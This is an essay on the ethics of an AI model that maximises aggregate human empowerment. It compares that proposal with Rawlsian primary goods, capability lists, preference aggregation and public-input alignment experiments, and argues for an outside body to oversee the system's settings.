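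Ian Carter thinks Rawls gave up on measuring overall freedom too soon, because we can measure it and it has a value of its own. As Liedtke explains, Carter also allows justice to include aims besides freedom, which makes Hart's examples much less of a problem. Hart's difficulty comes from combining a general measure of freedom with the rule that nothing else can justify limiting freedom. Liedtke points out that Rawls could have changed the rule and kept the measure.

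This reply supports the measure, but not an assistant whose only aim is to maximise it. If the objective contains only power, nothing else can justify a loss of power, and that is the rule that caused the trouble. Carter's position fits better with Heitzig and Potham's suggestion that an assistant could pursue other aims within a limit that protects people's power. Liedtke similarly accepts that a theory of justice could include a right to overall freedom among other rights, but not that overall freedom could be the standard for choosing the whole set.

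A measure of freedom can still reduce disagreement about facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* describes a causal view on which a person is unfree to do something if somebody else's action has made them unable to do it. People with different moral views can agree on whether someone is unfree in this sense, because they only need to know what caused the inability.

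People may still disagree about which obstacles make someone unfree. If Ana locks Ben in his house, most theorists would call him unfree. If a snowdrift blocks his door, many would say he is unable to leave but not unfree. Others reject the distinction because they think it has no principled basis and makes disability or poverty seem less important. Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't make the distinction either, since Ben's power falls by the same amount in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says someone might reasonably care about the difference, because leaving other people unobstructed is part of treating them with respect. But an assistant guided by the measure would have no reason to remove the lock before the snow if removing either had the same effect on everyone's power.

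### Things people value besides options

People also care about pleasure, friendship, beauty, religious duty and the absence of suffering. Cannell argues for empowerment because resources and abilities help people pursue nearly all of these things, so an assistant can help people gain them and leave the rest to those people. This is often right. An assistant that helps someone recover from an illness gives them more time with their friends, even if it knows nothing about friendship.

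Aiming for empowerment works less well when the assistant's own actions determine the outcome. Suppose an assistant planning a town centre can either keep an old church or replace it with a sports hall that offers just as many activities. Residents might have either "the church is still standing" or "the church has gone" as a goal, and the two count equally. If everyone has the same amount of power either way, the assistant is indifferent, even if nearly everyone in the town loves the church.

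A defender could reply that the assistant should let the residents decide. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would often have a reason to do so, because people have more power when they can make a choice themselves. But a vote gives each of 10,000 residents very little individual power over the result. Since the measure leaves out the power of groups, the assistant might score higher on it by offering each resident a choice of gym classes instead. The residents would be better off by the measure, but they might not consider themselves better off.

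Leaving these other ends out of the objective gives them no weight except where they affect people's power. A designer who thought suffering mattered in itself could add a small penalty for it, and facts about power couldn't settle whether that was a mistake. The decision matters a lot when, for example, two treatments leave a patient with the same abilities but one is much more painful. Almost any assistant based on human values would choose the less painful one, but an empowerment assistant would do so only if the pain affected what the patient could achieve.

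### Comparison with combining people's preferences

The main alternative is to have an assistant learn what people want. In an assistance game, a robot tries to maximise a person's utility function, which it does not know and has to learn about from the person's behaviour. Heitzig and Potham object that this assumes people have a true utility function and that the robot can identify it. In a multi-principal assistance game, the robot serves several people, so it also needs a rule for combining what it learns about each of them.

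Baum divides the decisions behind any such system into three kinds: whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. Designing an empowerment assistant requires all three kinds too, though the details differ.

| Decision | Empowerment | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to include | A list of people | A list of people |
| What to measure | A goal set and its level of detail | What counts as evidence of a preference, and whether to correct mistaken ones |
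| How to compare people | How many goals each person has | A common scale for their utilities |
| How to combine them | A rule with some level of inequality aversion | A rule with some level of inequality aversion |
| How to treat time and risk | Settings that the designer chooses | Each person's own attitudes, as far as the system can learn them |

Empowerment has no advantage over welfare when it has to be combined across people. Heitzig and Potham took many of their conditions from welfare economics, which uses similar ones to combine levels of welfare. A designer who could measure welfare on a common scale would reach much the same families of formula and would also have to choose a level of inequality aversion.

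The problem is harder if a designer has only people's rankings of the outcomes and no common scale. Arrow proved in 1951 that when there are three or more outcomes, no rule for combining rankings can satisfy a short list of modest conditions. A designer who uses empowerment avoids this result by treating its numbers as comparable between people, and a designer who uses preferences could do the same.

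Empowerment requires the designer to decide more about time and risk than learning people's preferences does. In the example of Ben's operation, a system that learned his preferences could learn how much risk he was willing to take, instead of applying the designer's ρ to him.

Knowing what people want can also remove a conflict. Suppose Ana only wants to garden, which she can do under all three policies, and Ben only wants to visit his brother, which he can do only under policy C. A preference-based assistant would choose C without having to decide how much weight to give each of them, because Ben gains and Ana loses nothing she cares about. An empowerment assistant would still count Ana's options, 16 under B and only six under C, and its choice would depend on ξ. Because almost everyone could use more options, an empowerment assistant may have to settle conflicts that the people themselves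 wouldn't have noticed.

Preferences can create conflicts too. Ben might want Ana to give up her religion. A preference-based system must either count that wish or justify excluding it, and people disagree about which preferences to exclude. An empowerment assistant gives no special weight to what Ben actually wants. Of the goals he could have, it counts Ana giving up her religion no more than Ana keeping it, so his disapproval gives the assistant no reason to limit her choices.

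People may also have a reason to mislead a system that learns their preferences. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that doesn't use chance and can produce three or more outcomes either lets one person decide everything or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting what they want. An empowerment assistant doesn't ask people what they want, so they can't gain by lying about it, but they could gain by seeming less capable than they are. If Ben acts helpless and the assistant concludes that he has half as many options as he does, his penalty doubles when ξ is 1, and the assistant gives more weight to helping him.

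Some researchers want AI systems to follow people's deeper values instead of their preferences. Heitzig and Potham cite work by Ryan Lowe and colleagues as an example, and object that this approach requires an even better understanding of what things mean to people. They make the same objection to a proposal by Alex London and Hoda Heidari based on people's freedoms, and add that its list of fundamental capabilities would be hard to compile. These are good practical reasons to prefer a measure based on how actions lead to outcomes. However, people could see which freedoms a designer had put first more easily in a short list of capabilities than in a world model with millions of states.

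## Whether the remaining choices are easier to justify to the public

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant serves all of its patients, and the managers set its inequality aversion, ξ, to 2. Ana, a patient who loses options as a result, could complain that people with her values have no good reason to accept this setting. Or she could accept the reasons but complain that the managers had no right to choose for her. Either complaint can be right when the other is wrong, because a dictator might choose a setting that everybody has reason to accept, and a fair vote might produce one that gives one patient no weight.

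### Means that suit many ways of life

Rawls's theory of primary goods is the closest precedent for justifying empowerment to people with different values. Rawls expected modern societies always to contain opposed religions and philosophies, a condition he called reasonable pluralism, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* explains. To compare people's shares of society's benefits without judging how they live, he looked for things that "a rational man wants whatever else he wants". Wolff (2022), in *The Indexing Problem*, lists these as rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, and income and wealth. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, where they don't know what position, talents or religion they will have. They would want more primary goods whatever their plans turned out to be.

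Cannell's argument from instrumental convergence has the same structure, because it supports giving people things that help with almost any goal. A Catholic and an atheist can both accept this as a reason for an assistant to widen Ben's options. Heitzig and Potham add that people can defend a duty to empower others by appeal to consequences, duties or virtues, so they don't have to share a moral theory to support it. This is an advantage over asking everyone to accept one account of the good life. But two people who agree that Ben should have more options can still disagree about how many options Ana should lose.

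Empowerment improves on primary goods in how it treats illness. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Arrow (1973) imagined one person who is content with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs. If they have the same income, Rawls's approach treats them as equally well off, and many people would agree. He also considered a haemophiliac who needs $4,000 of treatment a year to be about as safe from bleeding as other people. Equal income doesn't make this person equally well off. A measure of power can reflect the difference, because someone who spends $4,000 on treatment can do less with the rest of their income. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would give that person more weight without a separate rule about illness.

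### Turning several goods into one number

An arrangement that gives people more of every kind of primary good is clearly better by this standard, but one that gives them more opportunity and less wealth is harder to judge. Rawls therefore needed an index, a formula that combines the goods into a single number. He reduced the problem by giving basic liberties absolute priority and by requiring exact weights only for the least advantaged group. To find those weights, he proposed asking which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer, and he admitted that this relies on intuition.

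Critics thought this left too much open. Wolff's *THE INDEXING PROBLEM PART ONE* (2013) calls Rawls's treatment of the index "arbitrary in the extreme". Allan Gibbard points out in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979) that the index gives Rawls's principle its content, because we can't tell who is worst off without it. Arrow argued that weighing several goods against each other is in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction, the problem the list of goods was meant to avoid.

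Treating empowerment as the single good only seems to solve this. The formula converts money, health and legal rights into bits according to how far they help people attain goals, so the conversion rates depend on the goal set. Suppose Ana could have either a pay rise that brings 12 listed goals within reach or medical treatment that brings eight. The assistant chooses the pay rise. If the designer merges similar purchases so that the pay rise brings only six, the assistant chooses the treatment. The goal set therefore weights the different goods, as an index would, but someone who saw only the final number of bits would not notice the weighting.

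Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, describes a dilemma that Richard Arneson raised for Rawls. If an index of goods uses the same weights for everyone, people with unusual preferences can complain that their lives are being judged by somebody else's idea of a good life. If the weights follow each person's preferences, the index seems to turn into a measure of welfare. An assistant that gives equal weight to every possible goal is open to the same complaint, while one that learns which goals people actually have moves towards measuring welfare.

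Fleurbaey defends a solution he calls the fairness approach. One such index takes a standard bundle of goods and finds what share of it each person would accept in exchange for what they have. It respects each person's ranking of bundles without comparing how satisfied different people are. This might be a good way to compare Ana with Ben, but the assistant would have to learn how they rank the bundles, so it would no longer be goal-agnostic.

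Fleurbaey explains that Sen's method of relying on agreement between different weights can conflict with respecting people's own preferences, even when one person has more of everything and so seems better off whatever the weights. This can happen when people care about different things, for example if Ana cares mostly about her options at work and Ben cares mostly about his options at home.

| Comparison | Who or what comes out ahead | Reason |
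|---|---|---|
| Ana with 2 work and 9 home options, Ben with 1 and 8 | Ana | She has more of both |
| Ben with 1 and 8, or Ben with 9 and 2 | 1 and 8 | He prefers it |
| Ben with 9 and 2, Ana with 8 and 1 | Ben | He has more of both |
| Ana with 8 and 1, or Ana with 2 and 9 | 8 and 1 | She prefers it |

Together, the four comparisons imply that Ana is better off than herself. A goal-agnostic assistant avoids this contradiction by ignoring both people's preferences. If Ana's choices at work and at home don't affect each other, 2 options at work and 9 at home give her 18 combinations, while 8 at work and 1 at home give her 8. The assistant would therefore choose 2 and 9 for her, which is consistent but hard to justify to Ana, because she would rather have 8 and 1.

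### Whether more options favour some ways of life

Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that primary goods aren't equally useful for all ideas of a good life. They suit people who pursue separate plans, but they do less for someone whose ideal requires a particular kind of society. Adina Schwartz raised a similar problem that year with the example of a socialist who thinks that more than a modest amount of wealth is bad for people. Such a person has no reason to prefer more wealth to less, and would dislike living in a society that encourages everyone else to want more.

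Empowerment faces the same objection. In a religious village, for example, all the shops might close on a shared day of rest. An assistant that opened them would give each villager four more goals to choose from but take away one, living in a village where everybody rests. If every goal counted equally, the assistant would open the shops. Villagers could still stay at home, but this would not restore the common practice they valued. Someone who thinks of a good life as a series of individual choices would lose much less.

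Liberals usually reply that neutrality concerns the reasons for a policy. *Liberal Neutrality* distinguishes limiting which reasons are acceptable from requiring policies to have neutral effects. A new road helps commuters more than hermits, but a government can justify it without claiming that commuting is a better way to live. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *a political liberal interpretation of liberal neutrality* (2012) explains that, on this view, a state is neutral when it uses only coercion it can justify to the public, and it may promote things that everyone reasonably agrees are good. The essay warns that few things meet this standard when people disagree so deeply.

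In *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*, Kymlicka (1989) also answers critics who think that neutrality favours individualistic lives. He distinguishes three versions of this criticism and argues that each misreads liberal theory. On his view, a state can be neutral while people pursue shared ideals through churches, clubs and other groups.

This defence works better for a government than for an assistant that maximises people's power. Rawls could say that nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want. A maximising assistant would always have a reason to undo the arrangements through which groups limit themselves, so it would repeatedly affect the same kinds of community. The designer could protect the village by letting communities opt out, but somebody would then have to decide whether that choice belongs to the village or to the few residents who want to shop.

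Religious disagreement also affects the facts the assistant uses. Arrow imagined telling a Catholic that people behind the veil wouldn't know their religion and would therefore want all religions to be tolerated. The Catholic might reply that Catholicism is true, and that sensible people behind the veil would know this as they know other facts. Arrow strongly supported toleration, but thought the veil had only turned a dispute about values into a dispute about facts. Similarly, an assistant whose world model gives a person no power after death has taken a position that many believers reject, and its model leaves out the outcome that matters most to them.

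### Public reasoning or a fixed list

Even if people can accept the reasons for promoting options, someone has to choose which options count most. Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum disagree about who should choose. Both think justice concerns people's capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. This idea inspired Heitzig and Potham. *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning, 1990) discusses Sen's version as an answer to doubts about whether Rawls's theory enables everyone to pursue their own idea of a good life.

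Sen thinks the public should decide through open discussion which capabilities to include and how much weight to give each. He accepts lists made for a particular purpose but rejects a single permanent list drawn up by theorists, because people's circumstances differ and they learn from debate what matters to them.

Nussbaum proposes a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason, play and control over one's surroundings. She thinks every citizen should have at least a minimum of each, and that having plenty of one can't make up for lacking another. Her main objection to Sen is that promoting freedom in general is not a coherent aim, because some freedoms are trivial, others are harmful, and many limit each other. For example, women can't become equal unless men lose some of the freedoms they have had over them. She therefore thinks a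 theory needs a list to specify which freedoms to protect.

Lists can be compatible with neutrality. Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, argues that Sen's criticism of primary goods leads to a view on which the state may promote certain values, as long as it can defend them in the way public reasoning requires. On this view, a designer could rank Ben's ability to leave his house above his choice of wallpaper without endorsing any particular religion or career.

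Heitzig and Potham's objective follows neither Sen nor Nussbaum. Their neutrality condition rules out giving the central capabilities extra weight, and their derivation includes no public discussion of the result. A designer could add both the extra weight and the discussion. Nussbaum's approach seems better for basic protections, because an assistant has to act before public debate ends and people with little power are often the least able to make themselves heard. Sen's approach is more useful for setting numbers such as ξ, because no philosophical list determines whether ξ should be 1 or 2.

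### How one public index sets its weights

The United Nations Development Programme had to choose weights for its Human Development Index, which it has published since 1990. The index combines a country's life expectancy, education and income. The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq led its creation with help from Sen, who was at first sceptical of such a crude measure. They gave the three parts equal weight because they considered them equally important. Experts chose the weights, but governments and newspapers have argued about the rankings ever since.

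The *Human Development Report 2023/24* put Switzerland first, Norway second and Iceland third. The table shows the effect of giving education half the total weight and the other two parts a quarter each.

| Country | Health | Education | Income | Index with equal weights | Index with education at one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 0.989 | 0.924 | 0.988 | 0.967 | 0.956 |
| Norway | 0.975 | 0.937 | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.959 |
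| Iceland | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.952 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

The new weights reverse the order of the three countries. But no weights could put Chad above Norway, because Norway does much better on all three parts. Similarly, changing ξ can reverse the order of policies B and C but always leaves A last.

The index also shows how equal weights can hide surprising trade-offs. The UN agency used to take an ordinary average of the three parts, but since 2010 it has multiplied them and taken the cube root. The economist Martin Ravallion soon objected that the new formula puts a very low value on longer lives in poor countries. In a country with an average income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 55, an extra year of life raises the index as much as about $66 of extra income per person. In a country with an income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 82, it raises the index as much as about $6,200 of extra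 income. Few people would defend these values if somebody proposed them directly, but they follow from a formula that treats its three parts equally.

Ravallion could make this criticism because the agency had published its formula, which is good evidence that published numbers make decisions easier to challenge. But it took an economist to work out what the formula implied, and a reader who saw only "equal weights" could easily have found nothing to object to.

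Unlike empowerment, the UN index measures what people achieve. Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, explains why critics find this unsatisfactory. A starving person and a fasting person eat equally little, but only the fasting person could have eaten. A measure of options captures this difference, but nobody can directly observe options that people didn't take. Researchers have to infer them from a model of how people behave, which makes the inputs harder for the public to check than a country's life expectancy.

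### What experiments with the public have found

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, instead of trying to identify the true morality. In a later essay, Gabriel applies Rawls's ideas to AI systems that help run important social institutions, and concludes that the operation of these systems needs public justification and particular attention to the worst-off.

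In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling reject both following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless" as complete aims for AI, partly because both neglect the need to justify a system to the people it affects. They argue that a system should follow principles produced by a fair process. By this standard, Heitzig and Potham's proofs alone can't justify their formula, because they show what follows from certain conditions that Ben may never have had a chance to question.

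Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested one possible process in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants considered an AI assistant that could help members of a group harvest trees. Some fields had many more trees than others, so the assistant could produce the largest harvest by helping people who were already ahead. Participants who didn't know which field they would have were more likely to choose an assistant that helped the worst-off first, and to stand by this choice on reflection. They thought more about fairness, and neither their politics nor their attitudes to risk explained the difference. These results support some inequality aversion, but participants chose between only two principles, so we can't use their choices to work out how large ξ should be.

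For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Anthropic and a non-profit partner asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for an AI model through Polis, an online platform for deliberation. The researchers turned the results into a constitution and trained a language model to follow it. The model showed less bias across nine social categories than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well on language and mathematics tests.

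OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public opinion with the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and a language model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

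The study was more open than an internal meeting would have been, but OpenAI kept control of the outcome. Company staff chose the questions, and an internal review decided which proposals to adopt, postpone or reject. Changes to the highest-ranking rules were the least likely to be adopted. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and acknowledges that a largely automated process might not seem legitimate enough. Participants also judged each behaviour separately, whereas choosing ξ would require people to weigh one principle against another.

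In a follow-up described on OpenAI's alignment blog, participants rated features of possible answers from −10 to 10. People can evidently put numbers on what they want from an AI system, but combining those numbers is harder. One person may give a 10 to anything they like, while another may save it for matters of life and death. This is the index problem again, applied to opinions. Asking only once may also be a mistake. OpenAI's *democratic inputs to ai grant program update* reports that several teams in a grant programme for public input found that opinions often changed, sometimes from one day to the next.

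### Whether visible numbers are easier to challenge

Supporters of Heitzig and Potham's approach can argue that people will find it easier to challenge a few visible numbers than values hidden in a trained neural network. If the hospital's assistant chooses policy C, Ana can ask what it would have chosen if ξ had been 1. The managers can rerun the calculation and tell her it would have chosen B. She then knows which setting left her with ten fewer options and can argue for changing it.

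Written rules offer some of the same benefit. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* argues that publishing rules gives people something concrete to question and improve. But readers can interpret a written rule in different ways, whereas a formula with fixed inputs always gives the same ranking. OpenAI found that its ranking of answers depended on which language model applied the Model Spec. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on studies of the data that companies use to train models on human preferences. In a substantial share of cases, the listed principles conflicted or didn't favour either answer, so someone had to use judgement.

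The inputs are much harder to challenge than the formula. Ben could learn what ξ does and still have no way to show that the world model has miscounted his options. A public debate about ξ may distract from the goal set, which can change the result just as much.

Few people could predict what changing ξ would do, but designers can explain it with concrete choices. Arrow showed that Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off is the extreme case of a family of rules that someone behind the veil of ignorance might use. In each rule, a single number measures how strongly that person wants to avoid risk. If we measure how well off people are by how many options they have, these rules rank policies exactly as Heitzig and Potham's rule does, with ξ as that number.

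For example, a designer could ask people to imagine an equal chance of being Ana or Ben, and then to choose between two policies. Policy C would give them six options for certain, and policy B would give them either 16 or four. Most people could answer without knowing any mathematics. When ξ is 1, the rule treats B as equivalent to 6.4 certain options, so it ranks B above C. When ξ is 2, B is equivalent to about 5.5, so the rule ranks C above B.

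Designers would still need to interpret the answers carefully. Weidinger and colleagues found that people behind the veil were thinking about fairness more than risk, so someone might choose C for themselves and B for other people, or the reverse. A person might also want special protection for somebody's last choice, which no value of ξ provides. Designers should therefore show people several examples, including extreme ones, and let them reject the formula as well as choose its settings.

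The people who set the numbers may have interests of their own. Ana does better with a low ξ and Ben with a high one. They can see this without understanding the formula, once somebody tells them which policy each setting leads to. If Ana already has more influence over the hospital, she will probably get the setting she wants more easily. The assistant will then protect more of her power, which may help her keep that setting in the next review.

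*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025), by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, suggests borrowing a remedy from public administration. People often accept controversial decisions by unelected health officials when elected bodies oversee their institutions and the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. According to MINT's summary, *Paper in AI & Society (2025)* (2025), Schuster and Kilov think that none of crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions is enough by itself to make controversial decisions legitimate. For the hospital, their remedy would mean giving an outside body the power to change the settings and giving patients a right to appeal.

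Experts would still have an important role. CERTAIN's *New AISoLA contribution on Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* describes an argument for combining expert judgement, public participation and institutional safeguards, because neither experts nor votes are enough alone. Experts could work out which policies each setting leads to and test the world model for errors. Patients and other affected people could then compare the results in terms they understand, such as who would lose a choice of treatment and who would gain one. The reviewing body would need access to the goal set and the world model as well as to ξ. Otherwise, the managers could keep the value of ξ the public chose but change what the assistant does by altering the goal set or the world model.
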